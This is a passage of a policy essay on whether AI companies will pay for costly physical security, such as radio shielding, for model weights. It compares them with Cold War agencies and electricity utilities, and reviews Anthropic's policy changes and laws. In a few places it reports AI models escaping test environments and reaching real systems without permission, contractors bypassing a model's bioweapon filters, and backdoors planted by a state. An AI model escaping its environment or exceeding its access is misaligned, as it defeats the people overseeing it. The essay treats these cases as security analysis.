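The bandwidth limit resembles the one RAND recommends for SL4. But RAND meant a physical limit, and Anthropic's phrase "egress bandwidth controls" could equally describe software. A software limit is cheaper and easier to adjust, but an attacker who takes over the system that enforces it can also adjust it.

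All these controls take up staff time, because one person has to wait while another approves each request. But guarding the weights probably burdens few people. Miles Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, an essay from around early 2025, points out that almost no uses of AI models, even by the companies' own researchers, require direct access to the weights. A company can therefore restrict access to the weights without much changing most of its researchers' work, which it could not do if it moved them all into windowless rooms without their phones.

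### From requirement to recommendation

Anthropic also narrowed the ASL-3 standard in May 2025. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very skilled employees under a foreign government's control. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders.

Anthropic introduced the ASL-3 standard just as it was making that standard easier to meet, for reasons given in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). According to the changelog, one danger that ASL-3 addresses is that many people might get help with weapons from an unguarded model. They are more likely to get it through a general method of defeating the model's safeguards than through stolen weights, and few employees could steal the weights anyway. This argument is reasonable, and it is based on the threat, whereas the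 200-foot rule of the early 1950s was based on what stations could manage.

The larger change came in February 2026. Version 2.2 had required at least ASL-4 security, and perhaps something stronger, for a model that could dramatically speed up AI research. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund describe the old policy as a commitment to pause if the company could not introduce the required protections in time.

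Version 3.0 separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Security against state-level theft, "roughly in line with RAND SL4", is now one of the industry recommendations. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations if other developers don't, because the world could become less safe if a careful developer paused while others went ahead.

Anthropic still makes some commitments that depend on its competitors. If it has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It may resume once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all the competitors with such models have strong protections, Anthropic will match them, delaying its own work if necessary. If only one competitor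 adopts a better safeguard, and Anthropic could copy it at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to do so but will not necessarily delay its work.

None of these promises requires a delay in a close race where at least one company is poorly protected. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it would use its own judgement at the time.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. A personal defence of the change, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar promises. The old text did allow revision, but a promise that a company may withdraw when its rivals do less is weak evidence about what the company will buy.

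It is also unclear how much physical protection the old requirement would have produced, since version 2.2 left the details of ASL-4 for a future update. Anthropic's new recommendation probably wouldn't lead to shielded rooms even if the whole industry followed it, because RAND asks for SCIF-level protection only at SL5.

### A prototype without its walls

The February 2026 policy also introduced a roadmap of public, non-binding goals, and Anthropic promises to report whether it meets them. One of the first was to start one to three "moonshot" security projects. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), one candidate was a mock research environment, a very small, extremely secure imitation of the company's working systems. It would have isolated networks, a few tightly limited remote connections and "commensurate physical security controls". Anthropic wanted to find out how much productivity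 it would lose by working this way.

Anthropic chose the project by early April and gave itself until 15 May to list the necessary components and make a first analysis of costs and timetables. On 5 May it moved the deadline to 30 September to free resources for a broad set of more ordinary security improvements, which it expected to do more for safety. It also said its early discussions had left it "skeptical that isolated networks are a feasible path" within one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive.

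In October, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) reported that the company had built the prototype and was running workloads in it to measure the lost productivity. The company had also listed the controls it needed and begun putting them into production, and it planned to move some of the systems that run finished models into isolated environments "in the near future". But it "did not focus on commensurate physical security controls, in favor of other work".

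Anthropic is measuring the burden of security measures before imposing them, which is better practice than the Cold War agencies managed. NSA learned how much its NESTOR voice units burdened users only after the units had reached Vietnam. Anthropic also seems to have become less sceptical of isolated networks for finished models, where RAND's design suggests isolation is most practical.

But the trial cannot show how much guards, escorts or shielded rooms would slow people down. Anthropic did the quick part and put off the part with the longest lead time.

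In the same October update, Anthropic added a goal for the physical security of data centres, which it said mattered more now that it was building its own. A company that rents its computers has little control over the walls and power lines around them, so some of the earlier inaction may be because AI companies didn't own the buildings. The timing is good, since Anthropic can still include protection in its designs.

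But the goal is part of a longer list of security improvements, and Anthropic aims to achieve only "a strong majority" of the list by 1 July 2027. It could meet that target and still leave out some of the physical items. The deadline also falls after early 2027, when Anthropic thinks its models could plausibly start to automate the work of large research teams.

### Paying in time

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a six-week delay for the company's latest model to give researchers time to strengthen the safeguards. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that the company postponed the public release and limited employees' use of the model. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes a training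 delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said he might extend the delay if he was not satisfied in January.

Six weeks is a serious delay for a company in a race, and Amodei himself wrote of "costly delays" to earlier models. The decision is evidence that AI companies sometimes slow down for safety, but it is weaker evidence about shielding. Anthropic was worried that people would misuse the model or that the model would start hacking on its own, and delaying a release involves no changes to the building. A delay is also temporary, whereas the staff of a secure facility would have to put up with escorts and slow repairs for as long as it operated.

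Another measure Amodei announced could make physical security harder. Anthropic has brought in evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture and given them "employee-like access" to its models. This lets outsiders check the company's safety work, but strict security would mean reducing the number of people with access.

Companies have also given staff time to planning for SL5. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project that began in March 2025. A year later, its technical side had about 100 people, including security engineers from leading AI companies. Thiergart and colleagues thank 19 people by name, including four who work at Anthropic, OpenAI's chief information security officer, and a former chief information security officer at Google DeepMind. The list was unfinished, and the people on it do not necessarily endorse the whole draft.

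Senior security staff are scarce, so their time is a real contribution, but it does not commit their employers to build anything. The Task Force's stated aim is to give companies the option of SL5, and a company can help create that option without intending to use it.

### Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the rest

In 2025, Sella Nevo, who worked on RAND's security levels, found in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. SL2 is not meant to stop criminal syndicates or insiders. By his account, OpenAI had not committed to any concrete security measures, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

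Nevo was arguing for a government programme, and these examples helped his case. They are also out of date. Anthropic published five versions of its policy in 2026, and the other two companies' frameworks may have changed too. Nevo does not discuss Meta or SpaceXAI. A fair ranking of the five companies would need their current promises and some evidence of what each has built.

| Date | Measure | Physical or software | Status | Who says so |
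|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2024 | Anthropic: sweeps for surveillance devices and intruders | Physical | Planned, not binding | The company |
| May 2025 | Anthropic: limits on outgoing bandwidth | Unclear | In place | The company |
| May 2025 | Anthropic: two-party authorisation | Software and procedure | In place | The company |
| May 2025 | Anthropic: ASL-3 protection against sophisticated insiders | Both | Dropped from the standard | Published policy |
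| 2025 | Google DeepMind: SL2 for models that could help cause mass casualties | Both | Promised at the time | Nevo |
| 2025 | OpenAI: concrete security measures for models that make terrorism more likely | Neither | Not promised at the time | Nevo |
| Feb 2026 | Anthropic: security against state-level theft of weights | Both | Weakened to a recommendation, with some commitments conditional on rivals | Published policy |
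| Oct 2026 | Anthropic: prototype of an isolated environment | Mostly software | Built, after a postponement | The company |
| Oct 2026 | Anthropic: physical controls for that prototype | Physical | Put off | The company |
| Oct 2026 | Anthropic: physical security of its data centres | Physical | Promised for July 2027, as part of a longer list | The company |
| Nov 2026 | Anthropic: six-week delay to a new model | Neither | Announced | The company, through press reports |

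The measures clearly in place are software and procedures, except possibly the bandwidth limit. The evidence for them is the company's own statements.

Anthropic's policy provides for some outside checks. About once a year, a third party is to review whether the company followed its main procedural commitments, but not whether the results were good. This reviewer could confirm that Anthropic published its roadmap on schedule without finding out whether the bandwidth limits would stop a thief. Outside reviewers must also comment on the company's risk reports if a model can automate AI research and the public version of the report leaves out important information. A board-level trust can ask for such a review at other times.

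### Outside estimates

Outsiders' estimates of the companies' security are informed guesses. Jeffrey Ladish, a former member of Anthropic's security team, estimated in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (February 2024) that most AI companies were between SL2 and SL3. Thiergart said in her talk *Security* (May 2025) that she thought most of the leading companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, the most advanced might be starting on parts of SL4, and some were far behind.

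Neither speaker scored individual companies or described an inspection. Such broad estimates could also miss progress. Ladish recalls that Anthropic's security team grew from two people working part time in 2022 to a few dozen by early 2024. The ASL-3 controls came more than a year later.

Ladish also guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's total budget, though he stressed that he had no well-calibrated figure. MIRI estimated that shielding parts would cost less than 1 percent of the price of the racks. If Ladish is even roughly right, shielding is a very small part of the cost of SL5, so a company that rejected SL5 as too expensive might still be able to afford the shielding.

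The SL5 Task Force's project page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, judges that on the default path SL5 will probably not arrive before AI can automate AI research. The published dates support this judgment. Thiergart and colleagues want SL5 to be available by 2028 or 2029, but they cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028, and Anthropic considers automation on that scale plausible by 2027.

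The Task Force exists to change the default path, so it has a reason to make that path sound bad. The SL5 draft is meant most of all to protect the first models able to do AI research on their own, but if the Task Force is right, those models will have weaker defences for their early months or years.

### What has gone wrong so far

Most known security failures at AI companies have involved software mistakes or people with some legitimate access. The clearest case of theft is that of a former Google engineer indicted in 2024. Thiergart writes in *Security* that the engineer left with more than 500 documents about chip design.

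In April 2026 someone tipped off Anthropic about misuse by contractors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few people at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's systems and used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, then among the company's most capable. The route stayed open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it gave access to Mythos Preview without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

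The contractors used the model but, as far as the report shows, did not copy its weights. More worryingly, Anthropic had overlooked this route entirely. The company later wrote that its February 2026 risk report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and it raised its estimate of the risk at that time from very low to low. The designers of the Cold War programme made a similar mistake on a larger scale when they concentrated on radio leaks and neglected other side channels.

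Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems without permission. The models were taking cybersecurity tests with their safeguards deliberately off, and they reached the internet because someone had misconfigured an outside firm's test environment. According to CyberScoop, models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies also escaped from test environments that summer.

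These incidents are a good argument for isolated networks, because a computer with no cable to the outside stays isolated even if somebody gets a setting wrong. But the faulty environment belonged to another company, so an isolated network at Anthropic would have helped only if Anthropic had run the tests inside it.

In its spring risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic had already admitted finding errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It judged these errors tolerable for that model but not for more capable ones.

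Radio shielding would not have prevented any of these cases, which supports the companies' decision to work on software and access first. But the cases are weak evidence of how often spies listen from outside, because eavesdropping leaves no trace.

### Have staff resisted?

The best account of staff attitudes comes from Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI. He writes that employees get annoyed when a company asks them to follow fairly standard measures, such as using a company phone or logging in with a second factor everywhere. He expects a worse reaction to stricter rules, such as leaving electronics outside the office. He thinks companies therefore tighten security gradually and do as much as they think they can. He argues that a company couldn't sustain a measure that annoyed researchers enough to make them join a competitor.

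In *Security*, Thiergart describes another likely source of resistance. Security would be easier if engineers lived and worked beside a remote data centre, but she says none of them wants to move to the desert. She also thinks dividing up information as strictly as secret government programmes do would reduce companies' productivity too much.

Brundage and Thiergart both know the industry, but they describe attitudes and expectations. Neither names a company where staff refused or quietly bypassed a control, so this evidence is weaker than the example of the KW-26 cipher machines that ran without full suppression. The contractors who obtained a key did bypass a restriction, but they apparently wanted the models, and the restriction had not hindered their assigned work.

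The lack of documented cases of staff bypassing security controls may not mean much, because companies have so far described few of the controls that would frustrate employees, such as escorts, phone bans and windowless rooms.

### Silence about shielding

These commitments give no sign that an AI company has bought radio shielding, but it is hard to know how much to infer from the omission. Anthropic removes some details from the public version of its roadmap, partly to avoid telling attackers about its protections. Its full-time employees, board and oversight trust receive the complete version. A company would have good reason to leave out shielding, since a foreign intelligence service could learn from an announcement which site matters most and which method of attack to abandon.

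Secrecy probably doesn't fully explain the lack of disclosures about shielding. Anthropic has disclosed its bandwidth limits and two-party authorisation, which would also help an attacker plan, and it volunteered that it had neglected physical controls in its prototype. Shielding at AI companies therefore seems to be rare or absent in late 2026, though Anthropic's admission covers only one prototype at one company and not data centres.

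Anthropic would not be skipping shielding if it had checked and found that shielding was not worth the price. The company now has an inventory of the controls that extreme security would need, but its public update does not list them, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company has considered shielding.

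## Do AI companies face the same incentives as the Cold War agencies?

AI companies face only some of the same incentives. The agencies put off shielding mainly because its costs were obvious and its benefits were hard to see, and AI companies have the same reason to delay. They also have reasons to spend even less, since competitors could overtake them and much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on other people. But AI companies own what they are guarding, have far more money, and keep putting up new buildings.

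In some ways, American electricity companies are a closer match for AI companies than the Cold War agencies are. Most protected their substations with little more than chain-link fences until gunmen attacked one in 2013. Several then committed large sums to protecting them.

### The company's loss and everyone else's

If a foreign state steals a company's model, the company may lose sales and part of its lead. Its rivals then face a competitor that paid nothing for training, and the public faces whatever the thief does with the model. Economists call these harms to outsiders externalities. A company that counts only its own losses will spend too little on preventing theft.

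Some attacks might cost the company nothing. Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that plants a hidden flaw in an AI system for use in a future war. This would not reduce the company's profits in peacetime. Brundage points out that the public may never learn of a hack, so it could harm users and national security without hurting the company's finances or reputation.

*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) works out how much a company should spend to protect information if it cares only about its own losses. The company's expected loss is the chance that someone attacks, times the chance that the attack succeeds, times the money the company then loses. Spending on security makes an attack less likely to succeed, but each extra dollar helps less than the one before. The company should keep spending until another dollar would reduce the expected loss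 by less than a dollar.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose that a model faces a 20 percent chance of theft if the company spends nothing extra, and that spending *z* dollars reduces the chance as follows:

chance of theft = 0.2 / (1 + *z* / $10 million)

The first $10 million halves the risk to 10 percent, but the next $10 million only gets it down to 6.7 percent. The company wants the lowest possible total of spending plus expected loss. If a theft would cost it *L* dollars, that total is lowest when:

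(1 + *z* / $10 million)² = 0.2 × *L* / $10 million

For a private loss of $10 billion, the right-hand side is 200. Its square root is about 14.1, so the company should spend about $131 million. If the loss to society is $100 billion, the right-hand side is 2,000 and the best amount to spend is about $437 million.

The extra $306 million would cut the chance of theft from 1.4 percent to about 0.45 percent. It would save society about $967 million in expected losses, but the company only about $97 million. The company would therefore stop at $131 million, which is substantial but less than would be best for society.

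Shielding may not fit this pattern, because a company can't buy it in small increments. If the extra $306 million were the price of a single shielded building, the company wouldn't build it at all. An outsider who looked only for shielded buildings would find none and might conclude that the company was ignoring security, even though it had spent $131 million on other measures. Gordon and Loeb acknowledge that real security purchases come in discrete amounts, but they consider a smooth curve a reasonable first approximation.

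They also say that their model isn't meant for national assets or catastrophic losses. A company that could be ruined might sensibly pay more than its expected loss to avoid the risk. Advanced AI models may belong in both categories, so the example is a better guide to whether companies will spend too much or too little than to the size of the error.

They also found that, under some assumptions, it isn't worth spending much to protect extremely vulnerable information, because making it safe costs too much. An AI company might decide that a top-priority operation by a leading state would succeed against any defenses the company could afford, and spend its money on stopping criminals instead. That could be the right decision for the company even if it left the public exposed to the most dangerous thieves.

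### Paying for security in lost time

Brundage thinks that security burdens AI companies mainly by slowing their work, rather than through the expense emphasized in the example. If a company limits who can use the weights, fewer employees can contribute to the project, and if it divides up its research secrets, fewer people look at each problem.

If each dollar of security spending in the example also costs the company a dollar in delay, the best amount to spend falls from $131 million to $90 million.

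| Assumption | Best spending | Remaining chance of theft |
|---|---|---|
| Society loses $100 billion, no cost from delay | $437 million | 0.45% |
| Company loses $10 billion, no cost from delay | $131 million | 1.4% |
| Company loses $10 billion, delay doubles the cost of security | $90 million | 2% |
| Company loses $1 billion, no cost from delay | $35 million | 4.5% |

Delay also differs from the price of a filter because when one company falls behind, its rivals gain much of what it loses. If all the companies slowed down equally, none would fall behind. Nevo argues that a company that invests heavily in security puts itself at a disadvantage unless the other market leaders do the same.

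Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar argument in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He supposed that strict security would slow a company's research by 10 percent. The slowdown might hurt a company acting alone, but he thought the United States would be better off with research at 90 percent speed than with full-speed research that China immediately stole. He called this a tragedy of the commons.

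The comparison makes the choice look easier than it is, because it assumes that thieves will take everything if a company skips the security measures and nothing if it adopts them. The company's interests would still conflict with the country's if the numbers were less extreme. He also expected the government to impose strict security eventually, and thought companies would lose more time if they had to introduce it all at once. A company that agreed with him would have a selfish reason to start early.

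Competition can also push security spending up. If several companies have similar models, a thief will probably choose the easiest target, so each company gains by being harder to steal from than its rivals. But if the thief steals an equally good model from a rival, the careful company still faces a new competitor despite paying for security. Brundage wrote that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor. With leads that short, one company's carelessness makes the others' security much less valuable.

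### What the companies and the agencies have in common

The agencies could not be sure that anyone was listening, and AI companies cannot be sure either, so someone who wants to postpone the expense can always say that there is no sign of an attack. The inconvenience of protection is much easier to see, such as the heat the Signal Corps could feel inside Bell's 131-A-1 or the hours that a rack stands idle in a data centre.

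AI companies are also in a hurry, as the Signal Corps was during World War II. But the war ended in 1945, and the race between AI companies has no foreseeable end, so a company that plans to shield its buildings once the race slows could wait indefinitely. The longer it waits, the more buildings it will have to retrofit, and retrofits were expensive for the agencies too.

The differences are at least as important:

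| Difference | Cold War agencies | AI companies | Likely effect on the companies' spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who suffers from a leak | Mostly the government that pays for protection | The company, but also many outsiders | Lower |
| Competitors | No rivals for customers | Several close rivals | Lower |
| Staff | Many were soldiers or sailors, who could not simply resign | Researchers can join a competitor | Lower |
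| Who judges the spending | Budget officials and Congress | Investors, who see costs and delays but not the thefts avoided | Probably lower |
| Who owns the secret | The public | The company, which could lose billions | Higher |
| Money | Tight budgets in many offices | Hundreds of billions of dollars a year for computing across the largest firms | Higher |
| Buildings and machines | Tens of thousands of machines already in use | New data centres and frequent replacement of chips | Higher |
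| Speed of decisions | Years to agree on a policy | Sometimes weeks | Could go either way |

The first difference makes the Cold War history hard to apply to AI companies. The agencies guarded their own government's secrets, so in principle the same government paid for the shielding and suffered from the leaks. In practice, the office that would have paid for shielding often bore only part of the risk. An interception site that kept its Flexowriters under a waiver saved its own money, while the agencies that relied on its reports shared the risk. Even so, the agencies had much less reason than a private company to disregard the harm from a leak, and they still left many places unshielded, mainly because shielding was impractical or individual offices could not pay for it.

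The Cold War agencies' history is weak evidence for the economic argument, because that argument is about private companies and harm to outsiders. It is evidence of a separate problem, which is that people avoid protection that makes their work harder. AI companies could have both problems.

The speed of decisions is the hardest difference to judge. American officials took from 1958 to 1966 to go from an agreed emanations policy to NSA's own version of the national directive. An AI company's chief executive could order shielding for the next data centre in an afternoon and cancel it just as quickly. Government bureaucracy delayed protection, but it also kept requirements in place for years after the people who wrote them had moved on.

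The companies' biggest advantage over the agencies is probably that they keep building new data centres. A company that leaves physical security out of one may get another chance within a year or two, whereas the Signal Corps turned down a redesigned mixer and was still using the original in the 1950s.

### What electricity companies did after Metcalf

Electricity companies are a useful test of the economic argument because their customers bear most of the harm from a long blackout. The attack took place in April 2013 at Metcalf, a Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) substation near San Jose, California. A substation uses transformers to change the voltage of electricity on its way to customers. The largest transformers cost $3 million to $5 million or more each, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Physical Security of the U.S. Power Grid* (2015), and most are custom designs that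 are very hard to replace.

Such equipment usually stood behind a chain-link fence with no guard. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), the nonprofit that writes standards for the grid, had published voluntary advice on physical security since 2002. By October 2013 the advice listed 77 measures, but each company could decide how much risk to accept.

Some power suppliers had acted on their own. The Bonneville Power Administration, a federal supplier in the Northwest, had been improving security at its substations since 2001. In 2012 the Tennessee Valley Authority, also federal, moved guards to its most important sites, apparently because of copper theft. But security managers generally struggled to get money. According to the Congressional Research Service's *NERC Standards for Bulk Power Physical Security* (2018), security had to compete with other projects for limited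 funds, and it was hard to justify to company boards and to the regulators who set electricity prices. Without knowing how likely an attack was, nobody could calculate the benefit.

At Metcalf, several people outside the fence shot at the transformers' radiators with rifles. The cooling oil leaked out and the transformers overheated. The state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC, 2014), recorded 52,000 gallons of lost oil and $15.4 million in restoration costs, but no power cuts. In a later white paper, the commission's staff wrote that a similar attack in different circumstances might have been catastrophic.

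In February 2014 PG&E announced that it would spend about $100 million over three years on substation security, more than six times the cost of restoring Metcalf. The same month, Dominion Virginia Power said it would spend up to $500 million over five to seven years, though its plan also covered natural disasters and spare equipment. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees NERC, did not order a mandatory standard until 7 March. So both companies promised the money before they had to, although they may have expected a rule, since FERC's staff had been discussing best practices with utilities since the attack.

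PG&E was slow to keep its promise. In August 2014 thieves cut through a fence at Metcalf and stole construction equipment, and the security control room failed to respond properly to the alarms. Three days later, the company's head of security wrote to its president that her division's resources "remained unchanged from before the attack". She thought the company was years away from robust physical security. NBC Bay Area obtained the memo, and the grid-security campaigner Michael Mabee (2016) reposted the station's report in *Metcalf Attack*. PG&E replied that it had since added money and staff, and it had built a wall around Metcalf in early 2015. Marketplace (2023) reported that, by 2023, PG&E said it had spent $300 million protecting substations since the attack.

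Outsiders who relied only on the announcement in 2014, or only on the memo later, would have misjudged PG&E. Accepting or dismissing AI companies' promises on the basis of a single source carries the same risk.

The mandatory standard, CIP-014, took effect in stages during 2015 and 2016. Owners of large transmission systems must identify the substations whose loss could destabilise the grid, assess the threats to them, and carry out a security plan. An independent party must check their choice of substations and review the plan. The standard doesn't require particular walls, cameras or guards.

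By February 2018 NERC had audited about 45 percent of the companies with critical substations, and over 30 percent of those that had applied the test and found none. It had identified 19 cases of noncompliance. Eight posed minimal or moderate risk, two of which warranted a fine, and the other 11 were still under review. Spending on physical security also rose, nearly tripling between 2013 and 2017 at the Western Area Power Administration, another federal supplier.

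These figures mostly show that companies followed the procedure. In a 2023 presentation to FERC, NERC reported that companies were assessing their risks inconsistently, and that some had not done the expected studies or justified their decisions. NERC's board adopted a revised standard in June 2026 and asked for approval in July, according to *Summary of Proposed Reliability Standard CIP-014-4* (2026), a notice from IESO, Ontario's grid operator.

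Substations outside the standard may have changed much less. A practitioner writing for Energy Central twelve years after the attack judged that security at neighbourhood substations was "essentially unchanged". This is one person's opinion, and even if it is true, the lack of change isn't necessarily a failure. The California Public Utilities Commission found that most incidents on local networks were vandalism, copper theft and trespassing, and it warned against hardening every site as if it were critical.

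The electricity companies' record fits the economic prediction that they would spend some money on security, but too little. The Congressional Research Service could not tell whether the attack or the mandatory standard had done more to change their behaviour. PG&E built its wall after FERC had approved the standard but before compliance was due, so the timing is consistent with either explanation.

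AI companies may spend less on physical security than electricity companies because they could find it harder to pass on the cost. A utility usually has no rival for its local customers, and if regulators agree that a wall is prudent, it can raise its prices to pay for it. An AI company's customers can switch to a rival if it raises prices to pay for shielding. But model weights are worth far more to an AI company than one electrical transformer is to a utility, so the AI company has a stronger reason to protect them.

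The biggest difference for shielding may be that the Metcalf attack left obvious damage. Security managers could show their boards the bullet holes and leaking oil. If a spy in the building next door copied an AI company's encryption key, the company would probably have nothing to show, and might never learn of the theft.

### Is it worth guarding the weights at all?

If stolen weights aren't worth much, it is sensible for a company to spend little on protecting them. Security engineer Alec Muffett argues in *"Securing Model Weights" Considered Pointless* that weights will become less important to protect as AI advances. He bases this on the history of Unix, an operating system owned by the telephone company AT&T.

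AT&T let universities have the Unix source code under severe legal restrictions, but many people ignored them, and enthusiasts copied the code and passed it around. The struggle to control the code lasted from about 1975 to about 1995, when Linux, a free system whose code anyone could read, became a credible replacement on many kinds of computer. Most commercial versions of Unix then died out or survived in niches. Muffett sees the same pattern in governments' failure to control cryptography and the entertainment industry's failure to control the copying of music and films.

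He thinks AI is moving even faster. By his account, less than two years passed between the first public leak of a major technology firm's proprietary AI model and hobbyists running a 671-billion-parameter model on a $1,500 computer. He accepts that RAND's security advice would suit a company's strategy papers or staff records. But he believes that a developer does better by publishing its work and staying ahead through innovation, and that companies that rely on secrecy and regulation will lose.

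If he is right about the money, theft would cost a company much less than the example assumed. With a private loss of $1 billion instead of $10 billion, the best amount to spend falls to $35 million. Criticising the company for leaving its data centre unshielded would then be a mistake.

The Unix comparison has two weaknesses. First, AT&T gave copies of its code to universities because researchers needed to read it, whereas customers can use an AI model without receiving the weights. Second, a free competitor did more than the stolen copies to destroy the market for Unix. A model's owner may have only a few months before rivals catch up, but in a close race those months could be worth billions.

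Muffett's argument is also about who wins commercially. It does not cover models that could help someone build a weapon or automate AI research for a hostile state. An early leak of such a model could do great harm even if everyone would have had something similar a year later. His argument is therefore stronger for ordinary commercial models than for the ones the SL5 draft is meant to protect.

Brundage agrees that many models don't need strict protection, and he welcomes the open release of some. But he thinks some weights will always be worth protecting, such as those that cost billions of dollars to train or are used for very sensitive work. He argues against "security doomers", his term for people who believe that states will steal AI systems whatever anyone does, or that preventing theft would slow research too much to be worthwhile.

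Brundage's best evidence is that people already protect some extremely valuable things while keeping them usable. Nuclear weapons must be ready at short notice, yet no terrorist has stolen and used one. The organisations that vouch for websites' identities routinely keep their private keys safe, even though the keys would be worth billions to a thief and billions of people rely on them every day. He thinks good design could protect model weights in the same way.

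He also expects security to become cheaper. Single sign-on, which lets employees use one login for many services, made companies safer and saved their staff trouble. Governments and companies could share the cost of developing similar improvements for AI.

Neither example quite matches an AI company. Governments pay for nuclear security. The website keys are tiny, and an organisation that lost one could lose its whole business, so it has a strong reason to guard it. The examples still support putting the keys that unlock a model's weights in a heavily protected place, where shielding would help most. Brundage doesn't expect companies to protect everything, and suspects that guarding most research secrets would cost too much.

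Brundage and Nevo disagree less than their tone suggests. Brundage accepts that the companies' current efforts won't stop the most capable states. Some traditional measures would also defeat their own purpose. Requiring everyone at a leading American AI company to hold a security clearance would exclude many of the foreign researchers its lead depends on. Brundage is optimistic about what good engineering and shared effort could achieve, but his essay gives little reason to think that competing companies will achieve it on their own.

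Nevo goes further and proposes government-owned secure data centres costing tens of billions of dollars. He doesn't separate the cost of the security from that of the computers, so we can't tell from the figure how much extra a company would have to pay.

### How much can one history show?

The TEMPEST story is memorable because sensible people in it appear to act foolishly, which is also a reason to be careful with it. Anyone who looks for an organisation that neglected an expensive safeguard will find one, whether such neglect is common or rare.

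How an example was chosen affects how much it should change a reader's estimate. Suppose a reader thinks the share of organisations that skip costly physical safeguards is equally likely to be anything from zero to 100 percent. The reader would then put the chance that the next organisation skips one at 50 percent. If the reader picks an organisation at random and finds that it skipped a safeguard, that estimate should rise to 67 percent, though there would still be a one-in-four chance that most organisations don't skip them. If the reader instead chose the organisation because it was famous for skipping a safeguard, the estimate should stay at 50 percent.

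The many episodes in this history don't add up to a large sample either. The same few agencies recur, often with the same machines, and much of the story comes from one lecturer. It is even hard to say whether the agencies count as willing to pay for shielding, since the Signal Corps refused it in 1943, but by the 1980s the Defense Department was sometimes buying it without checking whether it was needed.

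Memorable stories also get repeated more than dull ones. Encyclopedias mention an open door on a Navy computer enclosure, but few people know that the Atomic Energy Commission bought more than 50 enclosures, perhaps because there would be little else to report if they all worked.

The other examples have a similar problem. Metcalf is famous because of a dramatic attack, and Brundage picked nuclear weapons and website keys because their protection had worked. A fairer test would list costly physical safeguards in many industries before checking what happened to them, then count how many organisations bought, maintained and needed them.

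## What would make AI companies buy costly physical controls?

The most promising way to get AI companies to buy physical controls is to require them for something the companies want, such as a defence contract or a building permit, and to set that requirement before construction starts. None of the main American and European rules on AI security yet requires radio shielding outside classified work. European and Californian law largely let each company choose its own level of protection. A US statute from December 2025 goes further, but only for AI that the Defense Department buys.

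### What the laws demand

The European Union's AI Act puts security duties on companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe. A company can meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice or by another method it can defend. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission can enforce the duties from 2 August 2026, for instance by demanding information or recalling a model.

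In the code's security commitment, companies promise "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection for their models and their physical infrastructure" (European Commission, *Safety & Security Chapter*). Each company decides what is adequate by naming the attackers it intends to stop. It must include insiders and outside thieves who do not work for a state, but it needs to include foreign intelligence services only if it expects them to attack.

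The code then lists measures that a company must take or replace with equivalents. The physical measures are limits on who may enter a data centre and regular inspections for intruders and hidden devices. Nothing on the list deals with emanations. A regulator could still argue that a company expecting state spies needs shielding, because the list is a minimum and the code's preamble says appropriate measures will often have to match the state of the art. That argument would be easier to win once one company had built a shielded data centre.

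*California SB 53* (2025) is closer to a disclosure rule. It requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework that describes, among other things, its cybersecurity practices for protecting unreleased model weights. The law sets no level of protection and doesn't mention buildings, so a company could comply by describing weak security, provided the description was true. The company may also leave out details that would help an attacker.

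Companies must keep the promises they publish, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law also protects safety staff who report violations. But the duty to comply gives companies a reason to promise less, because failing to build a shielded building breaks the law only if the company promised one. The fine is also small. At the rate estimated earlier, a data centre with $4 billion worth of racks loses $1 million of use if it sits idle for about 11 hours.

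Another gap in SB 53 is that companies must report the theft of model weights only if it causes death, injury or another kind of catastrophe. If a spy quietly copied a model, the company would usually not have to report the theft, even if it noticed.

New York's RAISE Act was stronger at first. The version the governor signed in December 2025 required "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). "Reasonable" is vague, but it would have let a regulator object to protection that was plainly too weak. In March 2026 the governor signed amendments that aligned the law with California's. The new duty covers "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights", according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, almost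 exactly the Californian wording.

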